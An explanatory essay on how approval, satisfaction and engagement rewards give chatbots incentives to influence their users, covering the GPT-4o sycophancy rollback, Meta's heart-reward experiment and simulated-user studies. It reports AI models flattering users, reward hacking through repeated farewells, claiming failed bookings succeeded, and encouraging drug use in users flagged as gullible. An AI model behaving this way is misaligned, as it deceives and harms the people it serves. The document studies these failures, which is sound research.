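# How approval and satisfaction objectives give a question-answering AI goals over its questioner

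## The argument that an approval reward gives an answering AI a goal over its asker

A question-answering AI is a computer system that answers people's questions and has no other way of acting on the world. The older literature on AI safety calls such a system an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Oracles were first proposed as a way to handle a machine much more capable than people. The machine would only answer questions, and humans would keep making the decisions. Today's chatbots fit the definition more loosely, since many of them also run code or browse the web, but answering people is still a large part of what they do.

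Developers who train such a system have to decide what counts as a good answer. They can compare the answer with the fact it is about, which gives an accuracy-anchored reward. Or they can use how favourably a person, the rater, judges it, which gives an approval reward. The rater may or may not be the asker, the person who put the question. Approval has a practical advantage because people can give it for any answer, including advice and essays that have no answer key. The worry is that under an approval reward the system can gain reward by changing the reader's state of mind.

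### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, some process gives it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more probable in similar situations. The system's rule for choosing outputs is its policy. The algorithm uses only the number, so if one answer gets a high score by being correct and another gets the same score by flattering the reader, the update strengthens both equally.

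Training requires far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Paid labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned from these rankings to give each answer a score. The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one, so a difference of zero means an even chance and a difference of one means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The score therefore measures only predicted preference, and an answer's truth affects it only to the extent that truth affected the labelers' rankings.

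Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two. For InstructGPT, labelers first wrote sample answers, and the base model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. A reward model was then trained using about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning followed on 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a formula for the result in the ideal case. An answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by exp(β·r), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. On this account, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already give.

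### The argument and its causal chains

With that machinery in place, the argument takes four premises.

1. The reward depends on a rating.
2. The rating depends on the rater's state of mind after reading: what the rater now believes about the matter, and how the rater feels about the answer.
3. The answer changes that state of mind.
4. Training makes high-reward answers more probable.

Therefore training favours answers for their effect on the rater's state of mind, whether or not the answers are true.

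Premises 1 and 4 describe the method, and premise 3 is hard to deny, since an answer that changed nothing in its reader's mind would be useless. Most of the disagreement concerns premise 2. A rater who can check an answer will often rate it highly because it is right, and then rewarding approval also rewards truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So approval training made this model more truthful overall. The argument still supports a conditional claim, that if raters prefer a less truthful answer, the reward favors that answer.

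The causal chain for an approval reward looks like this:

question → answer → reader's beliefs and feelings → rating → reward

The fact that the question is about appears nowhere on the main line. It can only join from the side, through what the reader already knows or takes the trouble to look up. Under an accuracy-anchored reward the answer and the fact meet directly:

answer + fact → score

A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could earn more reward by setting that variable through a path its own action can reach. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely as an instrumental control incentive. The definition compares the expected reward of the system's best decision, E[U], with the expected reward when the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d and the best decision's other effects stay the same, E[U(X_d)].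 The incentive exists if the two differ for every optimal policy. For a chatbot, the test is to imagine that the text of the answer stays the same but the reader is in the state of mind that a different answer would have produced. The rating changes, and so does the reward. Under the accuracy chain, the same substitution leaves the reward unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues also proved that a causal diagram admits such an incentive over X, meaning that some choice of numbers produces it, exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. In one of their examples, a system picks posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict. Another example, a university's model that predicts new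 students' grades, has the same structure as the accuracy chain. Its score depends on the predicted and actual grades, and no arrow leads from the prediction to the student.

A reward for accuracy keeps people's beliefs off the path from answer to reward only under some conditions. Whoever establishes the fact must not have read the answer first, and the answer must not influence the fact, as a forecast of a bank run does when depositors read it. The score itself is always on the path, whatever it measures. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives. No observation lets this agent rule out that the reward itself is the goal, rather than something in the world that the reward stands for, so the agent has reason to interfere with the way people provide it. Rewarding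 accuracy takes the asker off the path, but the agent still has that reason to tamper with the scoring.

RLHF complicates the approval chain. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, a reward model scored the answers, and no person read the ones that earned the reward. By the path test, no living reader stands between answer and reward. Everitt and colleagues recommend cutting the path this way in their click example, by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts. They require that the prediction concern the original user and exclude any change of opinion that the posts cause. A reward model built from ratings does not meet this condition, because the labelers gave their ratings after reading the answers, and those ratings already reflect whatever the answers did to persuade or soothe the labelers. Developers can also collect new comparisons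 on the latest model and train again, as Ouyang and colleagues note, which puts live readers back into the loop between rounds.

### Whose state of mind

Discussions of this argument often fail to distinguish three targets of influence. One is the asker who also rates the answer, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button. In this case, the answer changes the beliefs of the same person whose verdict becomes the reward, so the reward creates an incentive to control the asker directly.

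When a paid rater judges the answer, the reward depends on how the answer affects the rater, not the asker. InstructGPT's labelers were about 40 contractors who judged answers to other people's prompts, inferring what each writer had wanted without seeing the context in which the prompt arose. Any effect on the asker is then a by-product, though it may be a large one, since an answer that reassures a contractor will probably reassure the person who asked.

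Having a contractor rather than the asker rate answers removes one source of bias, because the contractor has no stake in hearing that a business plan is sound. But a contractor usually knows less about the asker's circumstances, which makes some errors harder to catch, and is influenced by their own dispositions and instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over questions with a fairly clear answer. Their labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so raters' preferences vary a good deal.

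Shapira and colleagues offer a conjecture about the difference, which they did not test. A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the asker because it seems kind or saves face, even if the rater doesn't share the asker's view. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer to see it confirmed. If the second reason matters much, bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the misconception by definition, while independent raters would share it only some of the time.

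The third target is what the asker does afterwards. Engagement rewards measure return visits or the length of a conversation. An answer affects these rewards by changing the asker's state of mind and, through it, their later behaviour, and the asker never has to judge the answer. An asker could think poorly of a system and still come back out of habit, and the reward would rise. InstructGPT had no such reward, because each training episode ended after a single response. But Ouyang and colleagues foresaw that a business building on the model may want users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which the users themselves may not want.

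### One question, three answers

Suppose an asker writes that the used car he bought yesterday knocks when the engine is cold. He thinks this is normal for the car's age and asks whether the system agrees. The cause is actually a worn bearing. The system could give the true but unwelcome answer that the noise most likely means a fault and an expensive repair. It could please him by saying, falsely, that the noise is normal for an old engine. Or it could evade the question by saying that engine noises have many causes, some of them harmless.

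The accuracy scores are based on reading the answers as a 90%, 5% and 50% chance of a fault. Each score is one minus the squared difference between that probability and the truth, once a mechanic has found the fault. The values in the other columns are invented but plausible, and use the same scale.

| Answer | Asker's rating | Rating by a contractor who knows little about cars | Engagement | Accuracy |
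|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unwelcome | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| False, pleasing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Evasive | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The asker rewards the answer he hoped for. The contractor cannot tell which confident answer is right and so chooses the cautious, evasive one. That answer also scores highest on engagement, because it leaves the asker with more to ask. The true answer ranks first only on the accuracy score, and even there the evasive answer does fairly well, because this scoring rule penalizes confident error much more than vagueness.

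If the starting model gives the true answer 60% of the time, the evasive one 30% and the pleasing one 10%, applying the reweighting formula with β = 5 to the asker's ratings raises the pleasing answer to about 59% and lowers the true answer to about 18%. With the accuracy score, the true answer rises to about 87% and the pleasing one almost disappears. The calculation uses only the starting probabilities and the scores, and involves no intention to deceive.

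### Sycophancy

The pleasing answer in this example is sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as a habit of siding with the user's stated or implied view, even when that view is false or unwise. They formalize it as the rate at which a model agrees with users on prompts where the user's stance is false. Gentle training raises the rate on a given prompt if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Strong training is less predictable, since a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh the averages. The rate also shifts less if the starting model almost never agrees with the error, because training then has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

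To see how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, the researchers took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and correction did on the rest. They then generated several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The prompts were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but the result supports premise 4 because behaviour followed the reward in both directions.

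Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false stance. It is the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that stops training from adding sycophancy, though they have not tried it in training. Whoever imposes the penalty must already know that the user is wrong. Approval alone does not supply that information, which is the kind an accuracy-anchored reward would use.

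### Early statements in the oracle literature

Yudkowsky raised this worry before RLHF existed. *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) discusses proposals to reinforce an AI with human smiles so that it would make people happy, and objects that a powerful system will find other ways to cause the smiles. Yudkowsky extends the objection to oracles. A system that answers questions well must search for good answers, so it has at least the goal of answering, and a naive version of that goal might lead it to fill the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions". This would be an extreme form of influence over the questioner, in which the system replaces difficult askers with easy ones. He also argues that sealing an oracle in a box does not make it safe if it can still talk to people, because people "are not secure systems".

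Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. According to LessWrong's summary of the paper, one danger was that an oracle could use social engineering to exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. They still concluded, cautiously, that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act. Bostrom discussed oracles again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is listed as further reading in Pablo's short Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Oracle AI*.

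Armstrong argues in *Oracle paper* that most designs for an oracle, or question-answering AI, leave it motivated to manipulate people through the content of its answers. One of his two remedies is an oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. However, a reward in training supplies only an incentive, and experiments are needed to determine whether the trained system acquires a matching goal.

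## A chatbot trained on its users' ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the update briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025, and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The update had added ordinary users' ratings to the reward. These users were rating answers to their own questions.

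### The new reward and the tests it passed

Like InstructGPT, ChatGPT is trained first to imitate sample answers and then by reinforcement learning, but its reward combines several signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

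The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal that OpenAI computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a sensible addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

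A new signal can do this even if the old one keeps its weight. In the used-car example, if the reward is the accuracy score plus the asker's rating, the true answer still comes first with 1.29, followed by the evasive answer with 1.25 and the pleasing one with 1.00. If the rating counts double, the order reverses, and the pleasing answer gets 1.90, the evasive one 1.75 and the true one 1.59.

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. It also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their reactions with reactions to the old one. The April update did well on the offline evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The update also did well in the A/B test, where users seemed to like it.

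That test was very unlikely to catch the problem. Its measures included side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had just begun to reward. The score would have risen whether the answers became better or only more pleasing.

OpenAI's internal experts talk with each new model before launch, in sessions the company calls vibe checks. A few said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

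OpenAI spent the weekend after the launch watching how people used the model. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Most of the changes OpenAI then promised concern release decisions. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions or when A/B results look good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates as well as large ones. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change to the reward lengthens the period over which users judge the model, but the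 reward still depends on whether they are pleased.

Neither account establishes how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't describe a training run that left out only the new signal.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta ran a cleaner comparison on its own chatbot, Meta AI. Users can attach a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction, to a message, and about one message in a thousand receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million logged answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart.

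P[Love] rewards satisfaction, but the researchers chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts correlated with retention, a measure of engagement. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. The versions had the same weights on a helpfulness reward and a safety reward and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

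| Weight on P[Love] | Change in users' hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is relative, with hearts rising from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Because the versions differed in only one setting and users were assigned to them at random, the cause of the rise is clear, unlike in the GPT-4o case. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] sometimes penalized appropriate refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Whether an answer was factual therefore had little influence on this part of the reward.

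The last column of the table shows reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a feature that happens to accompany good ratings. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the versions optimized for hearts tended to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. A reward for longer conversations would have discouraged this, so satisfaction and engagement rewards do not always encourage the same behavior.

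The farewells also suggest that the model had learned to use a phrase that went with hearts, rather than to work out what would please a particular reader. It said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had not asked it anything intelligible, which would be unlikely to please that person. The researchers suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should permit a farewell at the natural end of a conversation and discourage others. They measured tone, farewells and hearts, but not whether the model also agreed more often with users' mistakes.

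### Why agreement rises with training

The reweighting formula for RLHF shows how a reward that leans toward agreement turns into behaviour. Take one question in which the user states something false. Let a(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the falsehood and 0 if it does not, let r(y) be the reward for y, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives y. For the probability after training, π_β(y), the formula then reads

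π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating with respect to β gives

dπ_β(y)/dβ = π_β(y) · (r(y) − E[r])

where E is the average over the answers of the model as trained so far. Answers with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it. The rate of agreement, S, is the sum of a(y) · π_β(y), so multiplying by a(y) and adding up over all answers gives

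dS/dβ = E[a·r] − E[a]·E[r] = Cov(a, r)

The rate at which agreement rises equals the covariance of agreement and reward. Since a is 0 or 1, this covariance is S(1 − S) times the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and the rest.

In the used-car example, the pleasing answer starts with a 10% share and an asker's rating of 0.9, while the other two answers average about 0.37. Its share initially grows by about 0.05 per unit of β, which is the product of its share (0.1), the other answers' share (0.9) and the gap in ratings (0.53). At β = 5 its share is 59% and grows more than twice as fast, by about 0.12 per unit, even though the gap in ratings has narrowed a little. Training changes the model fastest when it is evenly split between agreeing and not agreeing.

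Shapira and colleagues give the condition for the whole change instead of the slope:

S(β) − S(0) = Cov₀(a, exp(β·r)) / Z(β)

The covariance is over the answers the starting model could already give. Agreement increases exactly when it correlates positively with exp(β·r) among those answers.

They also trace the gap in rewards back to the ratings. They pair every agreeing answer with every correcting one, take the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and average these, weighting each pair by how often the starting model produces it. If the ratings fit the statistical model behind the reward, agreeing answers earn more reward on average exactly when this average is positive. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few very persuasive corrections can outweigh many mildly unwelcome ones. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time against nine in ten corrections,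 but the remaining tenth are so clear that they win 99% of the time, raters choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons. Yet the average log odds are slightly negative, so gentle training reduces agreement.

Their penalty on agreement with a false claim has the size

λ = (1/β) · ln(M₁/M₀)

M₁ is the average of exp(β·r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its other answers. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. For the used car at β = 5, the penalty is about 0.51, which brings the pleasing answer back to exactly 10%. But the penalty applies only to agreement, and the asker also rates the evasive answer above the true one, so the evasive answer rises from 30% to about 52% and the true answer falls from 60% to 38%.

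A developer would also need an automatic detector of agreement, and users often imply a view without stating it. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. But they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty lowered sycophancy when a program generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

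### Where raters favour agreement

All of this depends on whether raters prefer agreement with false claims. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three human preference datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users of a public website who compared two models' answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers in the role of the user. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored each answer on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The model agreed with the human majority about 92% of the time on a labelled sample of prompts and answers.

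Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three. Part of this preference is healthy, because raters should favour agreement when users make valid factual claims. They did so by about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

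For invalid claims about morals or personal relations, the results differ across the three collections. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the common explanation, that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter, is too simple, because the pressure varies with the user's claim and with who gives the ratings. They add that in a collection full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a general link between agreeing and being rewarded.

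Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. In these figures, Chatbot Arena, the collection closest to that arrangement, shows by far the largest preference for agreement on invalid moral and personal claims. HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Arena across all claims, however, and the collections differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right. Still, thumbs ratings in ChatGPT resemble Arena votes more than they resemble the ratings in the other two collections, because the people who gave them wanted the answers for themselves.

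### Other routes to the same behaviour

A model can also become more sycophantic when nobody has rewarded agreement. Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, before and after DPO. They challenged its correct answers to factual questions with remarks such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

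The explanation is where the pairs came from. For about half of them, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming the large model's answers would be better. The large model also gave way under challenge 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained a new model on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the figure fell to 0.6%. Across 15 such combinations of models, the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving way accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

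Yet the preference pairs did not appear to reward sycophancy. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in. Chosen answers endorsed the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce sycophancy.

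The covariance result still holds, because a model trained with DPO always has the exponential form relative to an implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied each answer's probability. But that reward can't be inferred from the visible preferences. The preference pairs contained no conversations like those in the test, and the model generalized to the test conversations from differences that no inspection of single examples revealed. A developer who finds no flattery in preference data has therefore not shown that training on it is safe. The experiments cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of question, so they provide little evidence about how large this effect is in a system like GPT-4o.

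Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not fully explain the sycophancy, because the April update changed memory as well as the reward. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models on invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

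### What the flattered users thought of it

A satisfaction reward can correct a model's sycophancy, whatever its cause, only if users rate sycophantic answers lower. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they would. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In one example reported by The Decoder, a user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong and praised the user's intention to clean up.

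The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. An earlier preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments with 1,604 participants in more detail. In one, people read about a dispute in which the narrator was generally considered to be in the wrong, followed by an AI response that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

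In the live conversations, participants who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The differences were larger for the written disputes, at two points and 28%. Participants stated their intentions straight after a conversation, and the researchers did not follow up on whether anybody apologized. The researchers also could not know who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of the people whom the other model left willing to apologize may not have owed an apology.

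In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The preference was as strong among people who read about a stranger's dispute as among people who discussed their own. This counts slightly against the idea that a personal stake drives the preference, although the first group answered some of the questions from the narrator's point of view.

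This is close to the worst case for a satisfaction reward. If users in general rate as these participants did, agreeing answers get higher ratings on average, and training makes them more common. The ratings don't show the harm, because the people whose judgement had suffered gave the higher marks. Waiting longer before asking them may not help much. A measure of long-term satisfaction would register the damage only if the user eventually regretted the quarrel and connected it with the chatbot's advice. In the meantime the user is more likely to come back, which would increase a reward based on return visits. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions that develop around chatbot use, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or ascribed grand significance to them. This is a correlation, and people with delusions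 may both elicit such replies and talk for longer, but a reward for conversation length would reinforce the replies either way.

Cheng and colleagues point out that developers thus have commercial reasons to leave the behaviour alone. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not prohibit training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings or return visits as such.

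### Habit or aim

The GPT-4o update made the model's answers more pleasing, but this doesn't prove that the model was planning to please anyone. Users would have made the same complaints whether the model had learned a warm, agreeable manner and used it with everybody, or predicted how each user would react and chose its answers accordingly. The second model would have a goal over its questioner in the full sense. A test could distinguish the two by varying what the user wants to hear and checking whether the answers change to match. OpenAI's accounts don't describe such a test.

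Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on invented users, some of whom signalled that they were open to disagreement and others that they were not. The models agreed inappropriately with 14% of the most open users and 34% of the least open. So today's models adjust their agreement to how the user is likely to take a correction, and a uniform tendency to agree would not explain the difference. Imitation of human writing might explain it, since people also contradict a touchy person less than a receptive one. The study does not establish whether reward from users teaches a model to single out those it can please with false answers. To test that, researchers need to control both the users and the training, which they have so far done by simulating the users.

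## Simulated users who can be fooled: an experiment in training on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from a language model, which rated answers as a person in a given situation might. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to confirm bookings that had failed. When only a few users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit, it learned to encourage those users and advise the rest properly. The paper appeared five months before the GPT-4o update, and its models are small by present standards.

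### The training loop

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Williams and colleagues trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad. InstructGPT's reward model and DPO both need comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which a thumbs-up button doesn't provide.

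Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talked with simulated users.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings became positive examples, and the sixteenth with the lowest became negative ones.
4. KTO made answers like the positive examples more probable and answers like the negative ones less so, and the next round began with the updated model.

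The rating in step 2 was an average over the scores the simulated user might have given. If p(k) is the probability that the rating model assigns to score k, the reward is

r = Σ k · p(k), for k from 1 to 10

so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3 give a reward of 6. With 160 conversations per environment in each round, a sixteenth is only ten. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

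Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A patient is struggling with a habit such as gambling, drug use or theft | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | No mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
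| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user on |
| Political-questions | A user asks about politics and reveals a leaning | Agreement with the leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model gave almost no harmful answers, apart from some in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four environments within a few rounds and became more extreme with more training. One trained model told a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. Another told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't make a huge difference. Google's Gemma-2 models, in three sizes up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, although the researchers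 tuned their training less carefully.

The environments reward different kinds of influence. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the simulated user's taste is fixed in advance, and the chatbot only has to satisfy it. Action-advice is closer to the control incentive that Everitt and colleagues define, because the chatbot's answer can change what the user does. A separate model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead with a harmful act, and the program uses that probability to choose the outcome at random. A user who goes ahead reports a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot therefore got higher ratings by making the harmful act more likely, and it learned to do so.

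### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Every user in those first runs rewarded bad answers, which is not very realistic for therapy, where many people prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. They call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win that user's approval by harmful means. The chatbot received background notes on each user as its memory of earlier sessions. These notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and implied that the others were independent. The rating model's instructions also differed between the groups. For overspending, the researchers told it that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend and that other users wanted to hear advice against it.

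With only 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model still learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and behaved appropriately with the others. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a chef who shouts at his staff and his wife and asks for help with his anger. Both versions send the same message and differ only in the character traits in their notes. The model offered to help the independent Mateo find the roots of his anger. It told the gullible one that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

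A calculation with invented ratings shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and a warning a 3, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and a warning an 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that warns everybody averages 7.90, one that encourages everybody averages 2.14, and one that tells the groups apart and encourages only the vulnerable users averages 8.02. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, encouragement would raise its average only if more than half of users were vulnerable. Once it can, encouraging the vulnerable users raises the average however few they are, though the model may learn to do so more slowly when there are fewer cases. A developer watching average ratings would see an improvement of only 0.12 points over warning everybody.

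A merely agreeable model would have answered both Mateos alike, so this result is evidence of something closer to a goal over the asker. A model trained on paid contractors' ratings is less able to target individuals this way, because it usually knows nothing about the contractor who will judge its answer and can only learn what works on contractors in general. When the asker is the one giving the rating, the model has much more information about its judge, from the asker's message and any stored memory.

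Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, with more cautious wording. Training can produce this targeting, they write, but the incentive depends partly on how easily the model can identify vulnerable users. They varied the clues in further runs, with half of the users vulnerable:

- With no notes at all but fairly clear hints in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
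- With only subtle hints, it struggled to separate the groups after one message but had no trouble after two.
- With identical opening situations, it could learn a user's type only from the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.
- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, it again learned faster than with notes about gullibility.

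The colour result weakens the case for calling this a goal. The experimenters had arbitrarily paired liking red with being easy to persuade, so the model could have earned the full reward with a simple rule linking red to encouragement, without representing anyone's state of mind. But in the run with identical openings, no fixed label was available, and the model had to use what users revealed as they talked.

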